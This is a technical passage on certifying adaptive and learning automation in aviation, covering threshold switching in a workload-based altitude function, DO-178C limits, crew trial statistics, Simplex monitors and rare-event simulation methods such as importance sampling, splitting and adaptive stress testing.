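The function's past actions affect what it does next even in the version that does not learn, which has a single threshold of 70. Suppose holding altitude by hand adds 15 points to the workload estimate, and the pilot's other tasks account for 60. When she flies by hand, the estimate is 75, so the function takes over. The estimate then drops to 60, so the function hands altitude back, which raises the estimate to 75 again. The switching continues as long as her other tasks account for between 55 and 70 points. This problem would never appear in a simulation where the pilot's heart rate does not respond to the takeover.

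The usual fix is to set two thresholds, so that the function takes over above 70, for example, and hands back below 55. The gap between them has to be at least as large as the workload that the function removes. If holding altitude adds 20 points to another pilot's workload, the function still switches back and forth when her other tasks account for 50 to 55 points. With two thresholds, a tester can no longer tell from an estimate of 60 who is holding the altitude, because that depends on whether the estimate last crossed 70 or 55.

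Every hand-back is another chance to miss a tone. If pilots miss one tone in 1,000, and each miss is independent, the chance of at least one miss is 0.2 per cent on a flight with two hand-backs and 3.9 per cent on a flight with forty.

O'Hara and Higgins found no guidance on how to set such thresholds, how long a configuration should last before the next change, or how many configurations operators can manage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design guidelines do recommend notifying operators of an automatic change early enough for them to override it. The altitude function would not meet that guideline, because it sounds the tone as it hands back control.

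Switching instantly between flight controllers jerks the aircraft if their commands differ, for example if the conventional controller commands 2 degrees of elevator and the adaptive one commands 6. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest switching gradually, and letting the adaptive controller learn before it takes control.

### Pilot and function adapt to each other

Pilots also change with experience. According to O'Hara and Higgins, operators who trust automation too much can miss its failures, and those who trust it too little may increase their workload by constantly checking it.

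With the learning version, these changes can feed on each other. Suppose a pilot relaxes a little because the function has been reliable, and her usual estimate falls by 2 points. The threshold falls by 2 points as well, so the function takes over more often, which lowers her usual estimate further. If each 1-point drop in the threshold lowers the estimate by another k points, the total drop is

2 + 2k + 2k² + … = 2/(1 − k)

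With k = 0.5 the total is 4 points, and with k = 0.9 it is 20. If k is 1 or more, the threshold keeps falling until something else stops it. Testing the function with a simulated pilot who never changes would show only the first 2 points.

Faster versions of this have occurred in flight. Nguyen reports pilot-induced oscillations during a NASA programme on intelligent flight control in the mid-2000s. In these oscillations, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. He argues that adaptive control cannot mature without accounting for how the human in the loop behaves.

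### What happens to the trial counts

If the failure rate changes from trial to trial, three million flights without a failure still put an upper bound of about one in a million on the average rate over those flights, but they provide little evidence about the next flight.

Suppose the learning function fails once in ten million flights when new and once in 1,000 after a year of use. If testers start every simulated flight with a new function, they have a 74 per cent chance of completing three million flights without a failure. Their result is correct for a new function but wrong by a factor of 10,000 after a year of use.

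They could instead simulate whole careers, for example 3,000 pilots with 1,000 flights each. The learning rule stays fixed, so each career is a valid, independent trial as long as the simulated pilots are realistic. But this gives only 3,000 trials. If none contains a failure, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the share of careers with a failure. In an airline with 5,000 pilots, five could still have a function that has learned something dangerous, and those five might meet the failure repeatedly.

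After a change to the learning rule, results from the old rule apply to the new one only if engineers can argue that the change does not reduce safety. If a function updates after every flight, they would need such an argument each time, so they have to make one in advance that covers all the updates.

### Why DO-178C assumes fixed behaviour

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to write down what the software must do and then verify that the code does it. For a requirement-based test, someone has to know the correct output beforehand. In the original altitude function, an estimate of 72 should trigger a takeover, and the test passes if it does. In the learning version, 72 may or may not be above the threshold, so the tester can't know beforehand whether it should trigger a takeover.

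For such a simple function, engineers can rewrite the requirement as "take over when the estimate exceeds the current threshold" and test the threshold formula separately. But the certifier also wants the learned threshold to suit the pilot, and no formula defines suitability. For a neural network, engineers may be unable to write even the rewritten requirement.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that a learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a limited range, so testers cannot check every requirement at every value. In conventional testing, testers handle large input ranges by grouping inputs that the software should treat alike, and they measure how much of the code the tests have run. In 2016 neither technique had an equivalent for learned states. Testers learn little about a neural network's behaviour by running every line of its code, because the same lines run whatever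 the network has learned.

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues find that certification throughout civil aviation relies on the same assumption of fully specified behaviour.

Most of the standard is no harder to meet with adaptive software. Jacklin divides the guidelines of the earlier version, DO-178B, into 25 topics and marks six as more difficult. They concern performance requirements, detailed software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life-cycle data and the overall certification plan. Some developers argue that existing methods can satisfy every guideline. Jacklin agrees that they could produce all the documents, but objects that the standard has no measure of whether their content is adequate. The regulator and its representatives have to judge that, with no earlier approval for comparison.

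Nguyen lists five gaps, citing Jacklin:

- There are no agreed design requirements for adaptive control.
- Engineers find it hard to prove that an adaptive controller is stable.
- There are no standard high-fidelity simulations against which to compare controllers.
- Tools for monitoring the controller in flight are not ready.
- Nobody has worked out a certification plan.

DO-178C allows credit for high-fidelity simulation, but the lack of standard simulations leaves an authority with no common reference for deciding which simulations are good enough.

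In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) argues that standards work well in conservative fields, which can build on experience, but less well where innovation is faster. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he recommends safety cases, which are explicit arguments that link each safety claim to its evidence. A safety case makes it easier to see which evidence is missing, but someone still has to supply it.

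### Three hundred runs by thirty crews

Trials with real people are the obvious way to study how crews and automation adapt to each other. O'Hara and Higgins consider ordinary human-factors evaluation methods suitable if testers also examine the special features of adaptive automation, such as its thresholds and how long each configuration lasts. They recommend measuring workload, trust and situation awareness as well as the final result. A pilot might hold the right altitude throughout without knowing whether she or the automated function is in control. She would pass a test of the result alone, but the same confusion might lead to an error on a later flight.

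They also warn about applying existing research to real operations, because most studies used simplified systems and inexperienced participants with limited training. Some did not separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of having any automated help.

Suppose 30 crews each fly ten simulated approaches with the altitude function, and nobody misses a hand-back. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. But if some crews are more attentive than others, ten runs by the same crew provide less information than ten runs by different crews. In the extreme case, a crew that notices one hand-back will notice them all. The trial then contains only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent.

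The correction for correlated encounters in simulated traffic also applies here. With ten runs per crew and a correlation of r between runs by the same crew, 300 runs are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9r) independent runs.

| Correlation between runs by the same crew | Equivalent independent runs | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

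A trial without failures cannot show which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires some failures. Unless there is other evidence, it is safer to count crews. The 10 per cent is then an upper limit on the share of crews who would miss at least one hand-back in ten runs.

Hiring 300 crews for one run each would avoid the problem, but it would not show how a crew changes with experience. Running more approaches with the same 30 crews would show that, but the limit, counted by crew, would stay at about 10 per cent. Neither plan could come close to demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million. Crew trials are much better suited to measuring common behaviour, such as how long pilots take to respond to a tone, and to finding problems that no simulated pilot would have.

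### Freezing the adaptation

The simplest way to contain adaptation is to stop the learning before approval. Engineers let the function learn during development, fix all its parameters, and test the result as ordinary software. Every trial then tests the same system. If they retrain it later, they have a new version and must decide which tests to repeat.

Freezing removes the benefit of adapting in service. The altitude function would have either one threshold for all pilots or a separate frozen threshold for each pilot, each of which the tests must cover. Jacklin sees a larger loss for damaged aircraft, because engineers can store settings in advance for known speeds and altitudes but not for the infinitely many ways an aircraft can be damaged. Pilots also keep adapting to the software after it is frozen.

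Costello shows that software can have problems in new conditions even when its behaviour is fixed. He analysed test flights of a UH-1 helicopter, with a safety pilot on board, in which a system used laser scans to choose a landing spot. By the time of these flights, changes to the software no longer affected how it chose the spot.

In six scripted flights in Virginia, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem. Testers placed equipment cases on the ground as obstacles, and when they drove a golf cart into the landing zone, the system abandoned its approach. On one flight the system chose a spot too close to a road and another too close to people. Both spots met all its requirements, but the safety pilot took over and picked a better place.

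The next 15 flights took place at a Marine Corps base in the California desert. Marines chose the landing zones, and nobody had cleared the brush. On the first flight, the system found only two of four zones acceptable, although the safety pilot thought a human crew could have landed the helicopter with careful teamwork. Over the 15 flights, the system made 47 landings. The safety pilot stopped none of them for safety reasons, but on two flights he disagreed with the system about obstacles.

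Costello concludes that the system could do the job in controlled conditions but lacked a pilot's judgement in unanticipated ones. In the brush, its clearest failure was refusing to land, which might leave Marines without supplies but would not cause a crash. The landing spots near the road and the people are more worrying for a certifier, because the software met its requirements. The 33 clean landings rule out only unsafe-landing rates above about 9 per cent, and only on ground like that in Virginia.

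### Limiting how far it can adapt

Engineers can let the system learn but restrict each parameter to a range they have checked. For the altitude function, they might keep the threshold between 60 and 80. Wilkinson and colleagues make this a basic requirement for their example adaptive flight controller, whose parameters must stay within ranges that guarantee stability.

The certifier can now ask about the worst threshold in the range, whatever the pilot's history. Testing all 21 whole numbers from 60 to 80, with three million clean flights each, takes 63 million simulated flights. Engineers also have to justify assuming that nothing unexpected happens between the tested values, such as between 71 and 72. This is plausible for one threshold but much less so for a neural network, where the number of combinations grows with every parameter.

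A tighter range is easier to test but leaves less room to adapt. Nguyen calls this a fundamental trade-off, because limits make the controller more robust but worse at following commands. Stability can also remain a problem if the aircraft changes a lot, for instance through damage, and the limits may then exclude the settings that would save it.

Engineers need to limit how often and how fast a parameter changes, as well as its range. A threshold that jumps between 60 and 80 every second stays within its range but would be useless to the pilot. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest allowing updates only when there is enough useful information to learn from, which reduces drift in quiet flight.

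### A monitor and a simpler controller

A certifier can approve a simpler backup controller instead of approving everything an adaptive controller might do. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides by Rushby, describes this design, which computer scientist Lui Sha calls the Simplex architecture. The adaptive controller operates without restriction inside a safe region. A monitor checks how close the aircraft is to the edge of that region and switches to the certified controller when the aircraft reaches it.

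To define the region, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and keeps falling as the system settles. Suppose the aircraft is e feet from the correct altitude, and the certified controller reduces the error at a rate proportional to its size, so that de/dt = −ke for some positive k. Take V = e² as the Lyapunov function. Then

dV/dt = 2e × de/dt = −2ke²

This is negative unless e is zero, so once the certified controller takes over, the error can only shrink. If the monitor switches to that controller when the error reaches 150 feet, and the aircraft moves another 50 feet before the switch takes effect, the error never exceeds 200 feet. The same principle applies to a real aircraft, but the function is more complicated and must include at least the aircraft's vertical speed.

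The certifier no longer has to predict what the adaptive controller has learned, but she does have to trust the monitor, the sensors it uses, the switch, and the certified controller. Nguyen points out that engineers must know what to monitor and how to interpret it. For example, a monitor that tracks only altitude would not detect that the pilot has missed a tone.

The simpler controller also has to be safe at the moment of the switch. For the altitude function, handing control back to the pilot is a poor fallback, because the failure to avoid is a hand-back that the pilot doesn't notice. A plain altitude hold that stays on until the pilot presses a button would be better. Crew trials would then have to check whether pilots press the button out of habit without taking over.

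Rushby thinks engineers more or less know how to certify monitored systems of this kind, but he sees a problem with damaged aircraft. The certified controller's safe region is defined for an undamaged aircraft. After serious damage, the adaptive controller might need to leave that region, so either the pilot or an automatic switch would have to remove the limit at the right time. Rushby thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch for this and that pilots would never use a manual one.

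### Proving selected properties

A proof can cover every history at once. Suppose the altitude function contains a timer that counts seconds, and the program changes who holds the altitude only if the timer has reached 30. Each change resets the timer to zero, so changes are always at least 30 seconds apart. The proof does not depend on the threshold, so it holds whatever the function has learned, provided that learning cannot alter the timer or the program.

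Formal methods use mathematics and software tools to make such arguments precise and check each step. Wilkinson and colleagues considered these methods necessary because there are too many learned states to test. They expected their approach to fit within the existing regulatory framework, but some of the tools did not exist yet, and their analysis of the individual DO-178C objectives was incomplete. They recommended trying the approach on a real adaptive system.

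In a small example of a formal check, Costello reduced the decision to land at a given site to eight yes-or-no assessments, such as whether the site is large enough and whether the wind is within limits. The system may attempt a landing only if all eight answers are yes, which is one of 256 possible combinations. He expressed these conditions in a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to give certifiers evidence of what the system would not do. Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify helicopter pilots agreed that the assessments would be sufficient if the assumptions behind them were valid.

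The conclusions depend heavily on assumptions, including that the system recognises obstacles correctly, which is difficult in uncleared brush. Costello describes his proof as a preliminary example, not a verification of the software. Similarly, the timer proof does not show that 30 seconds is long enough or that the pilot hears the tone.

Some properties of learning systems are also very hard to prove. In 2018, Nguyen knew of no analytical or formal method for verifying that learned parameters reach the correct values within a given time. Standard Lyapunov theory can show that a system is stable, but not how close it is to becoming unstable. Engineers have well-known measures of that margin for conventional controllers.

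### Monitoring after approval

The certifier can also require the airline to record each pilot's threshold, the number of hand-backs and the pilot's response time in service. If the thresholds drift outside the range seen in testing, or responses become slower, the airline can switch learning off and investigate. These records cover pilots who have used the function for months, which is hard to reproduce in a trial before approval.

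Monitoring is a poor way to find rare failures before they do harm. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 flights a day, and the true rate of unnoticed hand-backs is one in 100,000 flights, ten times the limit. Monitoring would need 30 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and on average three would have occurred by then. A single unnoticed hand-back would also be weak evidence that the function exceeds the limit, since a function that exactly meets it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one in the same period.

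Slow responses are more useful as a warning because they are more common. If one flight in 1,000 has a response longer than ten seconds, the fleet will record about ten a day, and a doubling should become clear within a week or two. But fleet totals can hide a single pilot whose threshold has drifted, so the airline also needs limits for each individual function.

### FAA and EASA guidance in 2026

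US guidance has treated the two senses of "adaptive" differently. O'Hara and Higgins list nine guidelines on automation that changes its share of the work, all from the Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human-factors standard. Under one, adaptive automation should not start unexpectedly or when the user may not want help. Under another, it should start when the user ignores a critical amount of information, but the guideline does not define that amount.

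The report by Wilkinson and colleagues on software that learns in flight is FAA-funded research, not FAA policy. Nguyen said in 2018 that the FAA required flight-critical software to meet DO-178C or use another method the agency accepted, and that DO-178C did not address adaptive flight control. At that time, no adaptive flight control software was approved for commercial airspace.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since begun turning its guidance on machine learning into rules. According to its AI roadmap, it had already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. A second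 proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The 2025 proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it learns patterns from examples without such answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, as well as generative and hybrid AI. A proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper already discusses reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

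Engineers can train a model by any of these methods and then either freeze it before approval or let it keep learning in service. Permission to use machine learning in development therefore does not allow the altitude function to change its own threshold in flight. In a 2026 paper, EASA says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. For a function that learns in service, those data include every flight since the certifier last assessed it.

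## How can the number of trials be brought down?

If the altitude function fails once in a million simulated flights, measuring that rate to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million plain trials, of which only about a hundred end in failure. Engineers have several ways to concentrate the trials near the failures, and most of these can estimate the failure rate from far fewer trials. Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate their rate, so it is useful for other purposes.

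### Importance sampling

In the earlier example, the pilot is talking at the hand-back on one flight in 1,000 and misses the tone on one in ten of those flights. If she never misses it otherwise, the true failure rate is one in 10,000, so a thousand ordinary simulated flights would probably contain no failure.

The testers could instead have her talking at the hand-back on half of the thousand flights, which would produce about 50 missed tones. Talking would then be 500 times as common as in service, so each missed tone would count as 1/500 of a failure. The 50 missed tones would add up to 0.1 failures in 1,000 flights, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000.

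This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the real probability of a scenario x and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it. After n trials, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the trial ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the trial's weight. The testers can treat the automation as a black box, but they have to know the real probabilities of the inputs and be able to change them in the simulator.

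The reduction can be very large. For example, if a simulation has one random input, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails whenever the input exceeds 5, the failure rate is 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 350 million plain trials.

Now move the mean of the sampled input from 0 to 5. About half the trials fail, and a trial at x has the weight

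p(x)/q(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A failure at exactly 5 counts as about 3.7 millionths of a failure, and one further out counts as less. The number of trials for a 10 per cent error is

n = (M − 1)/0.1²

where M is the average of the squared results divided by the square of the failure rate. With plain trials M is about 3.5 million. With the shifted mean it is 6.7, so about 570 trials are enough.

### A failure region that nobody sampled

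Suppose the system also fails when the input is below −5. The true failure rate then doubles to 5.7 in 10 million. With the sampling mean still at 5, a trial lands below −5 about once in 10²³ attempts, so the testers never see the second region. Their 570 trials give an estimate of about 2.9 in 10 million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. Running 57,000 trials reduces the apparent error to 1 per cent, but the estimate is still half the true rate.

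In theory the estimate is right on average, because a trial that landed at −5 would count as about 2 × 10¹⁶ failures, but nobody will ever run enough trials for this to help. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* and warn that the usual diagnostic checks can miss the problem.

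Testers who know about both failure regions can easily get the right answer by drawing half the trials around 5 and half around −5, which again takes about 570 trials. In a simulation with hundreds of inputs, though, testers usually don't know how many failure regions there are.

The cross-entropy method searches automatically for a good sampling distribution. It starts with a milder definition of failure, adjusts the distribution towards the trials that meet it, then tightens the definition in steps. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, tried this on a problem with two inputs and two failure regions. With a single bell-shaped distribution, the method found only one region and reported about half the true failure rate, though the apparent error was mostly below 5 per cent. With two bell shapes it performed well. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance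 sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) still describes estimates as less stable when there are several failure regions.

### Too many inputs

Extra inputs can also make the weights too variable. Suppose the simulation has 20 other normal inputs that have no effect on the failure. The testers don't know this, and shift the mean of each by half a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies M by e^0.25, or about 1.28, so they need about 99,000 trials instead of 570. With 100 such inputs they would need about 48 trillion, far more than the 350 million plain trials they were trying to avoid.

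Importance sampling assumes that testers know which inputs are irrelevant and can be left alone, and that someone has found every failure region. These are probably the first of its assumptions to fail as a simulation grows. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of published test methods for automated driving, practitioners reported that they already used similar rare-event techniques but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

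This problem is worse for the learning version of the altitude function, because each trial is a whole career of flights and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Making busy flights more common also changes what the function learns.

Recent methods work better with many inputs, at moderate failure rates. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with a series of easier intermediate events. In numerical examples, the method gave accurate estimates for failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and its advantage over two other methods grew with the number of dimensions. The altitude function's limit of one in a million is already below that range. For simulators that take a lot of computation to run, *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*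 (2026) uses a faster statistical model of the simulator to decide where to sample. That model has to be fitted to some simulator runs, and it can miss a failure region if none of those runs comes near it.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If an encounter has to pass through stages A₁, A₂ and so on before it reaches the failure F, then

P(F) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(F|A_K)

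For two aircraft, the stages might be smaller and smaller distances between them. Suppose it takes six steps to reach the failure, each with a probability of one in ten. The testers run 1,000 encounters and save the complete state of the hundred or so that reach the first distance. They start 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random numbers, and repeat this for each later step. They then multiply the six measured shares to estimate the probability of failure, which comes to about one in a million. If all the runs were independent, estimating it to within a 10 per cent error would take about 32,000 runs in total, compared with 100 million without the stages.

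*Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) used splitting for a European project in which pilots, rather than controllers, would keep aircraft apart. Its model of eight aircraft has 9,088 continuous dimensions and about 10¹¹⁵ combinations of discrete states. Splitting is still possible with a model this large because the runs only have to progress towards a collision and need not cover the whole space.

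For two aircraft flying head-on, Blom and Bakker ran 28 million plain simulations in 12 hours and ten batches of 80,000 split runs in one hour. For eight aircraft, 14 million plain simulations took 207 hours, while twelve batches of 15,000 split runs took 7.5 hours. They merged the results of both methods into single curves, so the times do not show how much work each method needs for the same accuracy.

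Splitting worked poorly for equipment failures. In the two-aircraft case, making the equipment ten times more dependable made encounters within 2 nautical miles ten times rarer, so equipment failures caused nearly all of those encounters. One such failure was a breakdown of the shared radio link on which aircraft broadcast their positions, with an assumed probability of one in a million. A batch of 15,000 runs will almost certainly not contain this breakdown, so the later stages will have no instance of it to copy.

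Blom and Bakker had a version of splitting that handles such changes of mode for two aircraft, but nobody had yet extended it to more. In dense traffic at three times the 2005 level, their split runs never brought aircraft within 2 miles of each other. They therefore ran plain simulations with the link already broken and multiplied the results by one in a million, the assumed probability of a broken link. This is sensible, but it makes the final risk directly proportional to that assumption. The risk was about five times their safety target, and one of their proposed remedies was to require a link that breaks down five times less often.

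Splitting assumes that progress towards the failure can be measured, and this is the first of its assumptions to fail. Distance is a natural measure for collisions. The altitude function has no similar measure, because the pilot either hears the tone or does not, with no intermediate stages. Her workload might serve as a rough measure, but it would not account for tones missed because of a faulty headset.

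The stages also need enough variety in their starting points. Some versions of splitting create new starting points by making small random changes to old ones. If the changes are too small, the runs stay close together and can miss part of the failure region. Arief, Huang and colleagues found that splitting underestimated the failure rate by 30 to 40 per cent on their two-input problem.

### Fault trees with small simulations

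A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. It gives a quick estimate of the accident's probability if engineers know the probability of every branch, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the level of detail. *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, a NASA study by Thipphavong, uses a simple fault tree to divide the problem and small simulations to estimate the branch probabilities.

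The Advanced Airspace Concept is a proposed system in which computers on the ground keep aircraft apart. A main program resolves conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and a simpler one takes over in the last three minutes. After that come the collision avoidance system on board and the pilots' eyes. Thipphavong grouped all of this into six functions and found five ways in which they could fail together and allow a near-collision. In one of these, the ground system cannot locate an aircraft, and then the onboard system and the pilots fail to avoid the other aircraft. The probability is

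P(not located) × P(onboard system and pilots fail | not located)

One simulation estimates the first factor and saves the cases in which the system could not locate an aircraft. The next simulation starts from randomly chosen saved cases, so components that had failed in those cases are still broken. Some components serve several functions. A broken transponder, for example, makes an aircraft harder to locate and also disables its collision avoidance system. Multiplying separate failure rates would not account for this link.

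Nine small simulations covered all five failure modes.

| | Plain simulation | Fault tree with small simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 15.7 hours | 38.6 minutes |
| Near-collision probability | 2.6 in 100 million | 2.9 in 100 million |
| Collision probability | 8.9 in a billion | 9.7 in a billion |

The new method took about 4 per cent of the time the plain simulation took, or 7 per cent with an extra step that estimates the years between accidents. It needed fewer than half as many trials as the plain simulation's ten billion. The two methods' estimates differ by about 11 per cent for near-collisions and 9 per cent for collisions. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the plain simulation produced only 262 near-collisions and 89 collisions, which gives it standard errors of about 6 and 11 per cent.

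The analysis is fast enough to repeat with different assumptions, as each change took about an hour to test. When Thipphavong raised the chance that pilots fail to see and avoid the other aircraft from 30 to 50 per cent, the average time between near-collisions fell from 87 to 46 years.

The same idea can work for cars. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers emergency braking that activates when there is nothing to hit. It calculates the rate of this false braking by multiplying the rate of false collision predictions by the probability that one makes the car brake. It uses an upper confidence limit for one factor to keep the overall confidence level. False predictions may be much more common than false braking, so estimating their rate takes less driving. However, engineers must show either that the two factors come from equivalent data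 or that the braking probability does not depend on the system.

All this relies on a complete list of failure modes. Six functions that each work or fail have 64 combinations, and twelve have 4,096. Thipphavong reduced the 64 to five because some failures make others irrelevant. Thipphavong also assumes component failures are independent, but a more detailed simulation has more ways for components to affect each other. With adaptive automation, the branches can change too, because the failure of one sensor may alter which functions the automation performs and which the pilot performs.

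### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls everything random in the simulation and looks for the most probable way to make the system fail. "Adaptive" describes the search, and the system under test need not be adaptive. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each moment the program chooses how the pedestrian moves and how much noise the car's sensors pick up. It loses points for improbable choices and for runs that end without a collision. Over many runs it learns to produce collisions that need only slightly unusual behaviour.

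In one formulation, a failing run's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps. The highest-scoring run is the most probable failure, because adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

The search still takes many runs, which is a problem if each run is slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search for a failure in a fast, less accurate simulator. They then replay the end of the failing run in the slower, high-fidelity simulator and let the search program adjust its choices until the car fails there too. They move the starting point back a little and repeat until they reach the beginning of the run. If the program still can't cause a collision after repeated attempts, they discard the run as an error of the fast simulator.

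| Difference between the simulators | Steps in the cheap simulator | Costly steps, with guidance | Costly steps, without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The guided search needed between 5 and 44 per cent as many computationally intensive steps as the unguided search. In DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA, the guided search found a collision in 4,060 steps over ten hours. The driving software was a simple model that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the street, so collisions were probably easier to find than with a real product.

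The search gives engineers a failure they can study and fix, but it doesn't estimate how often the system fails. Koren and colleagues say that estimating the total probability of failure is not the goal. Suppose a system can fail in a million ways, each with a probability of one in a trillion. The most probable failure has a probability of one in a trillion, but the total failure rate is one in a million. They add that some failures in the high-fidelity simulator may have no counterpart in the low-fidelity one. If someone used the search to calculate a failure rate, a bias towards the low-fidelity simulator's failures could therefore lead to a serious underestimate.

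The share of failing runs in a search does not estimate a failure rate, because the search program is designed to cause failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that some studies report failure rates without any statistical evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

Guided searches can also concentrate on the largest group of failures. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), a search quickly found cases where a simulated car left the road. It had trouble finding a smaller group where the solver failed, and one attempt took 472 simulations.

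In a complex simulator, the first assumption to fail is usually that the tester controls the randomness. Koren and Kochenderfer require that the same choices always lead to the same result. CARLA's physics engine, which gave two different scores for one test with a fixed seed, does not meet this requirement. A failure found in such a simulator may not happen again on replay.

### Guarantees against underestimation

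A certifier can accept an estimate that is somewhat too high, but one that is too low could lead her to approve a dangerous system. Around 2020 and 2021, Arief and colleagues developed Deep-PrAE, a method meant to err only on the high side.

The method assumes that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario that is at least as extreme in every input does too. So if the function works in a 20-knot wind with ten radio calls a minute, it also works in any weaker wind with fewer calls. Each safe trial therefore shows that all scenarios milder in every input are safe too. The method treats all remaining scenarios as possible failures, so it can overestimate the failure region but not underestimate it.

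The boxes' jagged outline makes importance sampling inefficient, so the researchers train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary. They adjust this boundary until the region outside it includes everything outside the boxes. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of this enlarged region. The estimate is an upper limit on the failure rate, apart from a small sampling error.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car following another car, with 15 random inputs for the acceleration of the car in front. They report that 1,000 runs could show whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, with an error of about 1 per cent, in 400 seconds rather than the 3.7 months that plain trials would take. The 1 per cent is the sampling error in the upper limit on the crash rate, and the true rate could be well below that limit.

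Adaptive automation is likely to break the assumption about extreme scenarios. The single-threshold altitude function switches back and forth only when the pilot's other tasks create a moderate workload, so unnoticed hand-backs are most likely at that level. A safe trial with 80 points of other work therefore doesn't show that the function is safe at 65. This is unlikely to be a rare exception, because most adaptive automation behaves differently in extreme conditions.

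Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this assumption. They draw a share α of the trials from a region where they expect failures, and the rest from the real distribution. No trial can then have a weight above 1/(1 − α). With a confidence level of 1 − β, the failure rate after N trials is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

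where Z is the average of the weighted results and V is their variance. The limit holds even if the testers have looked in the wrong place.

One test of the method used adaptive cruise control. A simple formula, which assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, predicted which starting conditions would be safe. The simulated car braked at only 3 metres per second squared, so some of those conditions led to a crash. With ten times as many trials, the gap between the upper limit on the crash rate and the true rate shrank by a factor of about ten, compared with about three for plain trials.

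However, the last term in the formula means that a certifier needs many trials. At 95 per cent confidence it is about 8.6/((1 − α)N), or 17/N if half the trials come from the suspected region. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million trials, nearly six times as many as the rule of three requires for a run with no failures. In the two-region example, 570 trials would give an upper limit of at least 3 per cent, which is valid but too high to be useful. Even in the best case, with α at one half, the method beats plain testing only after about 110/p trials, when plain testing would already have produced more than a hundred failures.

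The method is therefore better suited to measuring a moderate failure rate precisely than to showing that a rate is extremely low. Dietrich and colleagues also need to know the real distribution of the starting conditions and to find a useful failure region. Finding that region is likely to be the first of these to get harder as inputs are added. If they can't find one, the limit is still valid, but the method no longer reduces the number of trials.

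*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives guarantees for single time steps without requiring the system's equations. Its test cases in CARLA were a car keeping its speed between 20 and 60 km/h on a straight road, and one car following another. These guarantees weaken over a long run. With ten steps a second and a risk of one in a million per step, the risk over ten minutes could be as high as 0.6 per cent.

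### The simulated rate and the real one

The methods that estimate a rate all estimate the rate in the simulation, which may differ from the real one. In the example with one input, suppose the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of the simulated 1. The real chance of exceeding 5 is then 2.7 in a million, nearly ten times the simulated rate. Neither the 570 trials nor the 350 million would reveal the error, because both sample from the same wrong distribution.

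Accelerated methods also rely heavily on the parts of the simulation that are hardest to check. Most of their trials involve strong gusts, broken equipment or overloaded pilots, the conditions for which engineers have the least real data. The rare failures in a plain simulation occur under the same conditions, so its failure rate takes longer to calculate and is no more trustworthy.

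## Why can a simulation that is good enough for research fall short for certification?

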